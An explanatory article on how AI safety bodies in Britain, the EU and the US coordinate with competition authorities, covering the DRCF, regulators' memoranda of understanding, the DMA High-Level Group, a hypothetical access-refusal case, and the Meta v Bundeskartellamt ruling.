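# How AI safety regulators and competition authorities coordinate

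## What AI safety bodies and competition authorities do, and where their work meets

AI safety bodies are public bodies that test AI systems or supervise their risks. Competition authorities enforce competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, to keep markets open to rivals. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so both kinds of body now deal with the same firms. They often look at the same decisions: who gets access to a model, when it comes out, and what the company tells its rivals about the model's faults. Since 2020, Britain, the European Union and the United States have tried several ways to coordinate this work.

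### What competition authorities do

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law in Britain. In the EU, this is done by DG COMP, a department of the European Commission. Two agencies share the work in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department.

Competition authorities all police agreements between rivals. Competing firms have to decide separately what to charge, how much to produce and when to launch. Secret price deals are the best-known offence, but an agreement to produce less or to hold a product back can break the same rules, even if the firms have good intentions. Many other kinds of cooperation are allowed. For example, rivals often write technical standards together, and the authorities accept this where customers gain more than they lose.

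They also act against abuse of dominance (in American law, monopolization). A company can legally be large, but it may break the law if it uses its size to shut others out, for instance by forcing customers to buy two products together or by refusing to supply a competitor. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports former Antitrust Division head Gail Slater's concern that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products through its prices or through better access to computing power.

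The third job of competition authorities is reviewing mergers, which they can block or attach conditions to if they have jurisdiction. In September 2026 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about $12.9 billion. The Justice Department is examining whether the deal could tie developers to Nvidia's chips and software. The European Commission has a harder time establishing jurisdiction, as Bologa explains, because EU merger review normally requires at least two of the firms to have more than €250 million each in EU turnover. Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million a year.

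Cases like these can take years, and control of a market can shift before they end, so some places have added rules that apply in advance. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules of conduct for very large platforms ("gatekeepers"). Since 2025, the CMA has been able to write tailored rules for firms with entrenched power in digital markets.

### What AI safety bodies do

Only some AI safety bodies, such as the EU AI Office, can give orders. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many purposes. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Commission can evaluate these models, request information and corrective measures from their makers, and apply sanctions, according to its *European AI Office* page. The Office has more than 125 staff in six units. One unit handles AI safety and another handles compliance,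 while others promote AI in industry, health care and public services, so the Office also has an interest in new companies doing well.

Britain's AI Security Institute has no such powers. It is a research body inside the Cabinet Office that aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test leading models before and after release, study how well safeguards hold up, fund outside research and brief ministers. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper for the body under its original name, argued that governments needed to understand AI better to regulate it well. Other bodies remained responsible for regulation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

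The American counterpart also tests and advises. It began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in June 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The federal government has since adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, and CAISI became CAISSI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes the change in terminology. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the unit's task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements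 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). How freely it can work depends on the White House. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration was reining the unit in.

The AI Office can compel a company to produce facts, and a company that refuses risks a penalty. Refusing the Institute or CAISI mostly risks goodwill, so those two bodies know largely what companies have agreed to show them. This difference affects what a competition authority can get from each body. The Institute and CAISI also lack obvious channels to competition officials. NIST names the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies among the bodies that CAISI coordinates with, but not the FTC or the Antitrust Division.

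### Four points of contact

**Safety rules can raise the cost of entering the market.** Suppose the law requires an evaluation that costs $5 million per model. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Data centres and advanced chips already make entry expensive, so a competition authority will ask whether the rule protects the public or the incumbents. Legislators can soften the effect by keeping the heaviest duties for the most capable models, as the AI Act does. Exempting companies by size would also exempt any dangerous model that a small company builds.

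**A competition remedy can require access that a safety body wants to restrict.** Nvidia has pledged to keep Hugging Face open and neutral between hardware makers. A competition authority could turn that pledge into a binding condition and require the platform to host everyone's models on equal terms. If somebody then uploaded a model that gives real help with making a chemical weapon, a safety body would want it taken down or put behind an identity check. A safety exception would solve this, but Nvidia could try to use it against models that run best on other companies' chips.

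**Rivals cooperate on safety.** In September 2026 President Trump brought together the heads of leading technology companies to sign a voluntary framework for regulating themselves, according to *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026). Safety officials tend to welcome such meetings, while competition officials want to know what else the companies discussed. Customers lose nothing if one company warns another about a new way to get round a model's safeguards, but if the two agree to delay their next models, customers lose products that competition would have brought them. American courts have separate tests for judging such agreements.

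**One authority may find evidence that another needs.** An official reviewing a merger may find internal emails showing that the company cut its safety tests short to beat a rival's launch date. A safety body would want to see those emails. Similarly, a safety tester's results may show that a small firm's model is as safe as the market leader's, which matters to a competition authority if the leader has been telling customers otherwise. In both cases, the official may have no right to share the evidence.

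### A refused request for access

In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder sells access to a powerful model over the internet. Birch, a smaller firm, uses that model in a product that looks for security holes in its customers' software. Birch then announces that it is training its own model. Two weeks later, Alder cuts Birch off and explains that criminals could use Birch's product to break into computers. Birch complains to the competition authority.

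Officials there start with market power. If Birch could switch to three other models of similar quality, Alder is probably not dominant and can choose its customers. If Birch could not switch, they ask how badly it needs this model. European courts traditionally made a dominant firm supply a rival only where the rival could not do business without the input. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed that test in a case about Google, which had kept another company's app off Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The court held that a dominant firm that has built a platform for outsiders to use can break the law by shutting one out, even if the outsider could survive without it. It also accepted that a threat to the platform's security can justify a refusal. Whether paid access to an AI model counts as such a platform is an open question. American courts are much more reluctant to make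 a firm deal with its rivals.

The authority would then ask for documents to test Alder's excuse. It would check whether anyone at Alder wrote about the misuse risk before Birch announced its model, whether Alder still supplies firms that sell similar products but do not compete with it, and whether Alder considered a milder step, such as logging Birch's queries or asking Birch to vet its customers. If the evidence did not support Alder's excuse, the CMA or the Commission could fine Alder and order it to restore access on fair terms. In an urgent case, they could impose temporary measures first. The Antitrust Division would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy.

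A safety body would ask what malicious users could do with the model, whether Birch's product weakens the safeguards, and whether criminals could get the same help from a model that anyone can download. Alder's reasons for acting would matter little. Staff would test the model on hacking tasks with and without Birch's product, and read Alder's records of past misuse. The AI Office could then require Alder to reduce the risk, and the British and American testers could report their findings and make recommendations. None of the three is responsible for making Alder supply a competitor.

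The emails may show that Alder wanted to hurt Birch even if the tests show that Birch's product helps burglars. A competition authority working alone might order access and leave the burglary risk in place, while a safety body working alone might endorse the refusal and give Alder a way to get rid of any rival that depends on it. A sensible order would probably restore access with conditions. Writing it takes both kinds of knowledge, because the testers know which conditions would contain the risk and the competition officials know which of them Birch could operate under.

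### The tools of coordination, from weakest to strongest

Governments have long had agencies whose work overlaps or conflicts. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) examines this problem in the United States. Sometimes two agencies do the same job, as the FTC and the Justice Department do in antitrust. In other cases, agencies have different missions but affect each other's work, as wildlife officials and border police do when they operate in the same stretch of desert. AI safety bodies and competition authorities look more like the second case. The paper covers pesticides, power lines and banks, and it was written years before AI safety bodies existed, so its lessons apply to them by analogy.

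**Informal contact** requires almost no resources. Officials call each other, or watch what the other agency is doing and adjust. One group of career officials from several American departments met over lunch for 25 years to swap information. Freeman and Rossi suspect that officials get a lot done this way. But nobody has a fixed responsibility, outsiders cannot see what happens, and the arrangement can lapse when people change jobs.

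**A memorandum of understanding** records the arrangement, often in fewer than ten pages. It can set out which agency leads on what. Under a 1954 agreement between the FTC and the Food and Drug Administration, only one of the two would normally bring a case against a company over its advertising of prescription drugs. Courts generally cannot enforce these documents, and agencies sometimes sign them and forget them. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines on federal land. Nine agencies signed a memorandum the following year, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A second agreement in 2009 replaced that process on paper, with lead agencies, deadlines and a single file for each project. Freeman and Rossi conclude that memoranda work best where the agencies see the need and do not disagree much, but they might disagree a lot over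 Alder and Birch.

**A joint work programme** commits staff to shared projects. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary forum set up in 2020, publishes one every year. Its members are the CMA and the regulators for communications, data protection and finance, according to the FCA's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* page; the AI Security Institute is not a member. In the closest American example in Freeman and Rossi, two agencies jointly wrote emissions and fuel economy rules for cars. After decades of keeping their distance, they pooled data, set up joint technical teams and corrected each other's cost estimates, while each kept its own model. This kind of work takes a lot of staff time and needs willing partners, since most joint policymaking by American agencies is voluntary, as *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* notes. It also needs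 someone else to settle disputes the partners can't resolve.

**A duty to consult** removes the choice about whether to talk. It comes in several strengths:

- Under American pesticide law the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies when it registers a product, which it could do anyway.
- Before it issues pesticide regulations, the EPA must ask the agriculture and health departments for their views, and if they answer in time it must publish their comments with its reply.
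- The energy regulator that licenses hydropower dams has to follow other agencies' recommendations unless they conflict with its legal duties, and it has to publish findings to support any refusal.

Stronger duties take more time and staff, and a duty that looks procedural can become close to a veto. For example, agencies must consult wildlife officials about projects that could threaten protected species, and ignoring the advice exposes them to penalties and to defeat in court. Under a weak duty, an agency can hear the advice and proceed unchanged. Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, adds an objection to coordination by statute in general, which is that it can blur who answers to the president for the result. For Alder and Birch, though, even the middle version would help, because the competition authority would have to publish the testers' warning and explain publicly why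 it ordered access anyway.

**An information gateway** lets one authority give confidential material to another. Freeman and Rossi treat information sharing as one use of memoranda, and describe a 2005 agreement that set out how the federal energy regulator could request trading data from the futures regulator and to whom it could then disclose them. Where a statute forbids disclosure, a memorandum is not enough, and the legislature has to create the gateway. The merger official could then share the emails, provided the official recognises what they mean and decides to send them. The drawback is mainly for the testers, the AI Security Institute and CAISI. They see models early because companies let them, and a company that expects its disclosures to be used in an antitrust case will disclose less. This is less of a problem for the AI Office, which can demand the information.

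**A binding decision** can require the agencies' agreement or come from an arbiter. The American interior secretary, for example, needs the EPA's consent before issuing rules on waste from coal mines. Such a requirement gives each agency a veto, makes negotiations long and expensive, and lets a lobby that wins over one agency stop both. As an example of an arbiter, Freeman and Rossi cite the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Congress created it after the 2008 crisis and charged it with resolving disputes between financial regulators, although the statute makes its recommendations in those disputes non-binding. Courts could also help resolve disagreements between agencies. Public Citizen's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection* describes the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey's proposal that a judge reviewing one agency's reading of the law should ask the other agencies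 in the field for theirs. The proposal developed around a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, but judges can still ask for other agencies' views.

**A merger of functions** puts both jobs in one organisation. Freeman and Rossi doubt that this helps much. Committees, officials and lobbies defend existing agencies, a president cannot reorganise on a large scale without Congress, and disputes tend to continue inside the merged agency. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed activities from more than forty agencies after 2001, but disputes over who handles drug trafficking persisted. A merger also loses the benefits of separate agencies, such as the chance for a second agency to catch what the first one missed. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing how far agencies'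 powers overlap, which a merger addresses, with how well the agencies coordinate. The European Commission contains both the AI Office and DG COMP, in separate departments, and still has to get them to talk to each other.

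## 2020–2022: British regulators set up a voluntary forum

In July 2020 the CMA, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Ministers were planning to make Ofcom responsible for protecting people from harmful content online, so the forum gave a competition authority and a safety regulator an early chance to work out what to do when their aims conflict. None of the three regulators supervised the risks of AI models, and the government did not create its AI safety body until 2023.

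### Why the regulators joined up

The founders were applying different laws to the same companies. For example, a social network funded by advertising tries to get as much data and attention from its users as it can. The ICO oversees how the network handles that data, Ofcom is concerned with harmful posts it promotes because they hold people's attention, and the CMA is concerned if its store of data keeps new rivals out. A rule from one regulator can change how the company behaves in the areas the other two oversee.

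All three were also about to take on new work. According to the forum's launch document, the government had asked the CMA in March 2020 to lead a taskforce on competition between digital platforms, with staff from the ICO and Ofcom. Ofcom was preparing to regulate video-sharing sites, and the ICO had written a code on how online services should treat children's data. Ofcom's *UK regulators join forces to ensure online services work well* (2020) adds that the arrangements for leaving the EU were about to end, which would widen the regulators' responsibilities.

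The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, attended the forum as an observer from the start and became a full member in April 2021. Banks and investment companies were moving online, as were scammers who impersonated them. Between April and September 2021 the FCA received more than 16,400 enquiries about possible scams, about a third more than in the same months of 2020. The FCA could act against illegal financial promotions, but Ofcom was going to supervise many of the sites that carried them.

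### How the forum works

The forum is not a legal body. Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), it gives its members no formal advice or direction, and each regulator remains accountable for its own work. The heads of the four regulators meet every quarter and elect one of themselves as chair for a year. They appoint a chief executive, for an initial term of two years, who runs the forum with a team from the four regulators. Gill Whitehead became the first chief executive in November 2021. The members normally split the costs equally. Each April they publish a plan for the coming financial year and a report on the last one.

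Each project has a sponsor, a senior official at one of the regulators, who deals first with any disagreement. Directors from each regulator can take it up next, and the four heads set the forum's overall direction. Their decisions should be unanimous, but even then they don't bind members. If the CMA wanted a platform to open up to rivals and Ofcom thought this would endanger children, the forum could bring the two regulators together but couldn't impose a decision. A regulator can leave the forum after three months' notice or at the end of the current workplan, whichever is later.

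The terms also require each member to be an independent public body with statutory powers to regulate digital services. The AI Security Institute meets neither condition, so it cannot join. The regulators can bring in outside organisations as partners on particular projects.

### What the first two workplans produced

In the DRCF's *Plan of work for 2021 to 2022* (2021), the regulators promised to create single project teams where possible, hold joint meetings with companies, and publish their findings together. The DRCF's *Annual report 2021 to 2022* (2022) describes the results.

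| Topic | Plan, March 2021 | Reported result, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Joint events and a report on tools for auditing them | More than 20 events and two papers |
| Design rules for online services | A working group with industry and government; trials of methods with companies | Workshops among the members |
| Online advertising | A shared way to assess harms to competition, consumers and privacy | Three internal workshops and a group of experts |
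| End-to-end encryption | A workshop and a published summary | Round tables with outside experts; no mention of a summary |
| Competition and data protection | A joint statement by mid-2021 | Statement published in May 2021 |
| Children's data and video-sharing sites | Joint meetings with industry and a review of how the two sets of rules fit together | Workshops with industry and joint research on age checks |
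| Skills | A study of options such as staff exchanges and a shared centre of expertise | Workshops and detailed plans for the following year |

The work on algorithms came closest to what AI safety bodies now do. One of the two papers describes three ways to audit an algorithm: checking whether the company followed proper procedures, measuring what the algorithm does with different inputs, or examining its code and data directly. The right choice depends on the possible harm and how the company uses the algorithm.

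The regulators also launched a website with more than 80 pieces of research from eight organisations, and began quarterly meetings with regulators outside the forum. The annual report, which is the forum's own account of its work, contains much more about events and papers than about changes in what companies do. The main exception is a case about Google's web browser, in which the CMA used its own legal powers and consulted the ICO.

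The DRCF's *Plan of work for 2022 to 2023* (2022) covers the forum's second year, when the members wanted to move from building the forum to producing results. The ICO and Ofcom planned to develop a joint procedure for supervising services that children use and test it on invented scenarios. The CMA and the ICO would look at Apple's limits on tracking by apps. All four members would study the market for independent audits of algorithms and advise organisations that buy algorithmic systems on what to ask the seller. The plan also included networks of specialists in subjects such as cloud services, and research on how to help companies whose new products fall under several regulators.

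Two of the promised results were joint statements on how online safety relates to competition and to data protection. The CMA and Ofcom published the competition statement in July 2022. The ICO and Ofcom wrote the one on data protection, which the DRCF's *Joint Statements* page describes as a commitment to make the online safety and data protection rules fit together and to help companies comply with both.

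Other countries soon set up similar forums. British officials had shared their experience with the Dutch and Australian competition authorities and with Canada's privacy commissioner. Dutch regulators announced their forum in October 2021, and Australian regulators followed in March 2022 and Canadian regulators in 2023. All three forums include the national competition authority and the regulators for privacy and for media or communications. The Dutch forum, like the British one, also includes a financial regulator. Unlike the British forum, Australia's has a separate online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. In Britain, Ofcom regulates online safety in addition to its older duties.

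### The memoranda beneath the forum

Regulators use the forum to discuss common problems. To share confidential documents or decide who should investigate a company, they rely on agreements between pairs of regulators and on the laws behind those agreements.

The ICO and CMA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021), which replaced a 2015 version, is fairly typical of such agreements. It is a statement of intent that binds neither side. Each regulator will alert the other to any possible breach it finds of the laws the other enforces, and will consult the other on anything that could have significant implications for it. Both commitments are "at its discretion" and subject to legal limits on disclosure. Each regulator asks before using the other's information in court or passing it to anyone else. The memorandum has no procedure for dividing up cases, since the two enforce different laws.

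The CMA and Ofcom can both enforce competition law against broadcasters, telecoms companies and postal firms, so they need a procedure to keep a company from facing two investigations of the same conduct. Their *Memorandum of understanding* (2016) covers these shared powers. It is "not intended to have legal effect", but it explains how the two regulators will apply statutes and regulations that do.

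The CMA and Ofcom always consult each other before either first uses its competition powers in a case that both could take, or launches a study of a market in Ofcom's sectors. They also talk early about any other work by one that might significantly affect the other. For instance, the CMA will warn Ofcom about a study of a different industry if the results could affect telecoms. During an investigation, the authority in charge may invite the other to internal meetings, but generally not to those where it makes decisions or meets the companies.

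Under the rules on case allocation, an authority that has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach has ten working days to send the other enough information to understand why. The other then has seven working days to reply in writing with its view of which authority should take the case. They consider, among other things, which authority knows the sector, which has dealt with the company before, and whether the CMA needs the case to set a precedent. They should agree within a month of the first disclosure. If they have not agreed two months after the first authority had enough information to suspect a breach, the CMA normally starts a formal procedure in which it has the final say. The CMA can also take over a case that Ofcom has already begun.

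To share information, each authority appoints a relationship manager who tracks joint work and looks out for new issues. During a case, each shares whatever it reasonably believes the other needs for its part in the investigation, and the lead authority sends progress reports. They can also lend each other staff, but the authority making the request must explain why its own people can't do the work.

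The law limits all this sharing. The main limit is Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002, which prohibits the CMA from disclosing information it obtained about a business through its official work, unless an exception in the Act applies, such as the company's consent.

Stricter rules apply to leniency information, which a company hands over when it confesses to a cartel in the hope of a lower penalty. The authority that holds the material has to tell the company before passing it to another authority. Unless the company agrees otherwise, the second authority may use it only to enforce the competition rules or prosecute a cartel. It must also give the company at least as much protection from penalties as the first authority does. These rules are meant to keep companies willing to confess. AI safety testers who depend on voluntary access to models have a similar problem, and an agreement between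 them and the CMA could address it in the same way, by naming the purposes for which the CMA may use a test result.

The allocation procedure would be harder to reuse. It works because the CMA and Ofcom apply the same law and only need to decide which of them will do so. When Ofcom enforces competition law, it must set aside most of its other duties, including its duty to protect audiences from harmful material. It may consider such matters only if the CMA could too. The memorandum therefore does not help much if Ofcom, as a safety regulator, objects to what the CMA wants to do.

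### Competition and data protection

In May 2021 the CMA and the ICO addressed conflicts between their aims in *Competition and data protection in digital markets*, which begins with the ways those aims support each other. When the CMA studied online advertising, it found that Facebook gave people no choice about whether it used their data to personalise adverts. Users accepted this because their friends and family were on Facebook. More competition would give people alternatives, and companies might then compete on privacy. A rule that stops a dominant platform from combining data from its different services could also serve both aims by protecting users and reducing the platform's advantage over smaller firms.

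The regulators discuss two sources of conflict. One is a competition remedy that makes a large platform share data with its rivals. If the data is personal, more companies will handle it. The regulators think careful design can solve this. The remedy should require no more sharing than is necessary and proportionate, and build in data protection from the start.

The other conflict arises when a large company interprets privacy law in a way that suits its business. A company that owns a search engine, a video site and an advertising service might argue that data can move freely among them because they have the same owner, but that sending the same data to an independent advertising firm would violate users' privacy. Under this interpretation, smaller firms would lose access to the data, and companies would have a reason to merge. The regulators reject it. Transfers inside a corporate group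 must comply with data protection law like any others, and neither privacy law nor competition law has a general rule that favours them.

They were already dealing with a case of this kind. Google planned to stop its Chrome browser from supporting third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies follow people between websites, mainly to target adverts. Google wanted to replace them with its own tools, the Privacy Sandbox, which it said would be more private. But many websites depended on the cookies for their income. In a Google trial that the CMA analysed, publishers lost about 70 percent of their revenue in the short run when they could not offer personalised adverts but their competitors still could. The CMA worried that advertisers would move even more of their spending to Google.

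The CMA opened a formal investigation in January 2021, and the ICO assessed the same proposals under data protection law. The two regulators coordinated what they told Google. In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google that gave both regulators a continuing role in overseeing how it developed the new tools.

The Google case is some evidence for the regulators' view that such tensions are "surmountable". But it is only one case, and a favourable one, because Google was still designing the tools and could change them, and the CMA had the power to hold Google to its promises. In November 2021 the ICO published an opinion telling the advertising industry that privacy and competition are not "tradeable", so a company cannot excuse harm to one by pointing to a gain for the other. That is reasonable guidance for companies, but the regulators still had no rule for cases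 where every available design harms one of the two.

### Online safety and competition

The July 2022 statement, *Online safety and competition in digital markets*, is closer to the problem AI safety bodies and competition authorities face today. In it, the CMA and Ofcom sort the interactions between their work into three groups: cases where the two aims support each other, where they conflict, and where a powerful company uses safety to restrict competition more than necessary.

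They start with how competition and online safety can support each other. If people can easily leave a service that exposes them to abuse, the service has a reason to deal with the abuse. Advertisers can apply similar pressure. The CMA had recommended that Google and Facebook tell advertisers more about where their adverts appear, mainly to weaken the two companies' hold on the market. That information would also help brands avoid paying for adverts next to harmful posts, so the platforms would earn less from such posts. Safety rules can also support competition, because people may be more willing to try a new service if they know that every service has to meet basic safety rules.

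A competitive market can also produce better safety tools. Small platforms often cannot develop their own software for moderating posts or checking ages, so they benefit if several suppliers offer it at a reasonable price. The regulators worry that large platforms might buy these suppliers, and suggest that competition powers could help prevent this.

The regulators acknowledge that competition helps only up to a point. People often cannot compare the risks of two services before using them, and some people seek out harmful material. They add in a footnote that easier switching will not do much for users who seek illegal content or do not notice that something is harming them. Ofcom would therefore need its own powers even in a very competitive market.

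Safety rules can also reduce competition by making it more expensive to start a new service. The Online Safety Bill, which Parliament was then debating, reserved some duties for the companies with the widest reach and required Ofcom to consider how its measures would affect small businesses. Ofcom also promised to ask more of the biggest firms and not to burden smaller or less risky services disproportionately.

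A competition remedy can stop a company from protecting its users. Some platforms had complained that they could not keep people safe if regulators forced them to connect their services with those of other companies. The CMA and Ofcom would first check whether such a claim was true and, if the risk was serious, look for ways to reduce it.

The CMA and Ofcom had already tried this on a small scale. In 2021 the government asked them how a code of conduct could secure fairer terms for news publishers that depend on Google and Facebook. A badly drafted code might have forced the platforms to carry harmful articles, or to pay for them. The two regulators advised the government to add a few words that let platforms still refuse such articles, which gave Ofcom the exception it wanted and kept the CMA's rule about fair terms. A disagreement about whether to open up a service at all would be harder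 to solve through wording.

The third group is about companies like Apple and Google, which control how other businesses reach their customers. The regulators say these companies have a "quasi-regulatory" role, since anyone who uses their platforms has to follow their safety standards. A company may have good reasons for its standards, but it may also compete with the businesses that have to meet them.

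The main example is Apple's treatment of cloud gaming, in which a distant computer runs a game and streams it to the player's phone. Apple would not allow a single app to offer a catalogue of streamed games. It argued that every game needed its own App Store page so that parents could see its age rating, and that Apple's own parental controls did not work on streamed games. The CMA found that some controls, such as a limit on screen time, could apply to the gaming app as a whole. It also found that most of the services already displayed age ratings themselves and that several had their own parental controls. The CMA concluded that the restriction harmed competition disproportionately.

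Officials would need to ask much the same questions in the hypothetical case of Alder and Birch. The regulators planned for Ofcom to help the CMA judge such claims, because Ofcom would know more about what keeps users safe. Clear safety standards would also help, since a platform could not easily justify restrictions that go far beyond them.

For conflicts that remained, the CMA and Ofcom promised to be open about the trade-off and to keep any harm to one aim proportionate to the problem they were trying to solve. They did not say which of them would judge this, but in practice it would be whichever regulator was using its powers at the time, after talking to the other. The Bill required Ofcom to think about small businesses, but the CMA wrote only that it "may at times need to consider" the effects of its decisions on safety.

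Neither regulator had its new powers yet, so the statement is mostly a plan. Ofcom had already worked with the CMA on the market study behind the cloud gaming example, and the two expected to work together more on such questions once Ofcom took over online safety.

### The case for a legal duty to cooperate

In November 2020 the government asked the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom whether they needed more help to work together. They replied in May 2021 that they saw possible long-term barriers to cooperation. According to the House of Lords Library, their suggestions included legal duties to consult each other and cooperate, and some shared secondary aims for digital regulators, such as benefiting consumers and citizens.

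In December 2021, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Digital regulation: joined-up and accountable* (2021), which argued for statutory duties and stronger oversight by Parliament. The committee welcomed the forum, but only as "a small step", according to UK Parliament's *Digital regulation still not joined-up and effective enough* (2021). It thought the existing system was not rigorous or accountable enough to deal with gaps and overlaps between regulators, and it named advances in AI as one of the challenges ahead.

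In a July 2022 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022), Baroness Stowell argued that Parliament needs to oversee regulators more closely and in a more coordinated way. She said technology changes too fast for detailed rules, so regulators have to work from principles and use their judgement. This gives them more discretion, and they need to coordinate how they use it. The forum's structure supports her argument, because no one is responsible for problems that fall between two regulators, even though each regulator answers for its own decisions.

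The government replied on 28 March 2022 and agreed with some of what the committee had written, according to the law firm Wiggin. That month, the minister in charge told the forum that it had a "vital role to play". But the forum stayed voluntary, and its terms of reference from that September gave it no new powers over its members.

Parliament later created a narrower duty. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA its power to write tailored rules for technology companies and requires it to consult Ofcom on some of these decisions. The CMA and Ofcom's *Memorandum of understanding* (2024) describes how this works. Ofcom can also recommend that the CMA use its powers against a particular company. The CMA must reply with reasons within 90 days and publish a summary.

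The duty to consult has two limits. The CMA can skip consultation if it considers that the burden would outweigh the benefit, and it has to consult only where it thinks both authorities could act under their shared competition powers. A risk to users' safety does not trigger the duty, even though Ofcom is now the online safety regulator.

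## 2022–2024: The EU writes cooperation into law

The EU gave its regulators legal duties to work together two years before Britain's 2024 Act did. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of September 2022 created a permanent group of regulators to advise the Commission. In July 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a competition authority may have to consult data protection authorities when its case depends on data protection law. The AI Act of June 2024 required the national bodies that check AI products to report possible competition problems.

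### The High-Level Group

The DMA often affects other regulators' work. It requires the largest messaging services, for instance, to connect with smaller ones that ask, which raises questions about privacy and telecoms law. Article 40 therefore ordered the Commission to set up a High-Level Group of regulators. The Commission did so in March 2023 through a decision, the European Commission's *On setting up the High-Level Group for the Digital Markets Act* (2023), which gives six seats each to:

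- telecoms regulators
- data protection authorities, with five seats for the national authorities' board and one for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions
- competition authorities, through the European Competition Network, which links DG COMP with its national counterparts
- consumer protection authorities
- media regulators

Most of the 30 representatives run a national authority. They serve for two years and can serve a second term. The head of DG COMP chairs the group jointly with the head of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy.

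The group advises when the Commission asks it to. It can comment on general questions about enforcing the DMA, on how to keep the DMA consistent with other laws, and on whether the DMA's rules need to change to cover new services. It also reports every year on how the DMA interacts with the rules that its members enforce. Members try to agree, and vote by simple majority if they can't. The Commission normally calls one meeting a year, but has to call another if most members want one.

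The High-Level Group has no role in live cases. If the Commission were investigating whether a gatekeeper had shut rival AI assistants out of its phones, the group could discuss AI assistants in general but could not advise on that investigation. Like Britain's DRCF, it cannot tell its members what to do. Its main advantage over the DRCF, which a regulator can leave, is permanence, because only legislators can abolish it.

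The authorities that enforce the AI Act have no seat on the DMA High-Level Group. Legislators fixed the list of members almost two years before they adopted the AI Act, and the Commission cannot add to it alone. According to the European Commission's *DMA High-Level Group* page, members regularly invite AI Act regulators to their meetings, but guests have no vote. The AI Office also has access through DG CONNECT, which it belongs to and whose head is one of the group's two chairs, while national AI regulators depend on the invitations.

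The group also has a sub-group on AI, which looks at how the DMA fits with other rules that apply to gatekeepers' AI services. In May 2024 the members announced that they would watch how AI affects competition in digital markets, as Agence Europe's *High-Level Group for DMA wants to keep a closer eye on advances* reported. They adopted a longer paper on the subject in December 2025.

### Meta v Bundeskartellamt

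For individual cases, the most important rules come from a dispute over Facebook in Germany. To open an account, people had to accept terms that let Facebook's owner, now called Meta, collect data about what they did elsewhere. This covered their activity on Instagram and WhatsApp, and on other companies' websites and apps that contained Facebook tools such as the Like button. Meta linked this data to people's Facebook accounts and used it to target adverts. Dating services and political parties had these tools on their sites, so the data could reveal very private information.

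Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that Facebook had more than 95 percent of the daily users of private social networks in the country. In February 2019 it decided that Meta was abusing this dominance. People who wanted to stay in touch with their friends had no realistic alternative, so they had not given the free consent to data collection that the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) requires. The extra data also made it harder for companies that obeyed the law to compete. The Bundeskartellamt barred Meta from combining the data without valid consent.

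Meta went to court in Düsseldorf, and the judges there referred several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the CJEU's judgment, the Düsseldorf judges doubted whether a competition authority could decide that a company had broken the GDPR. Legislators had given that job to data protection authorities, and Meta's lead authority was in Ireland.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on 4 July 2023 that a competition authority can find a breach of the GDPR if it needs to do so to decide whether a company has abused its dominance. Digital companies compete for personal data and use it to compete, so an authority that had to ignore data protection law would miss much of what they do. A GDPR breach can be a "vital clue" that the company is using unfair methods, though it does not prove an abuse. The competition authority still cannot fine anyone under the GDPR and,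 as Taylor Wessing's *ECJ decision in the Facebook case* (2023) notes, it does not take over the data protection authorities' work.

No EU law explained how the two kinds of authority should consult each other. The Court filled the gap with the duty of sincere cooperation, a principle in the EU treaties under which the Union and its member states must help each other carry out their tasks. It derived a procedure:

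1. The competition authority checks whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it has to accept that ruling on the GDPR, but it can draw its own conclusions about competition.
2. It consults the data protection authorities if it is unsure what an earlier ruling covers, if they are still investigating, or if nobody is investigating and it believes that the company has broken the GDPR. It may have to wait for their decision.
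3. The data protection authority has to respond within a reasonable time. It can send information that settles the doubt, or explain whether it will take the matter up with its counterparts in other countries.
4. If it does not respond in time, or has no objection, the competition authority can carry on.

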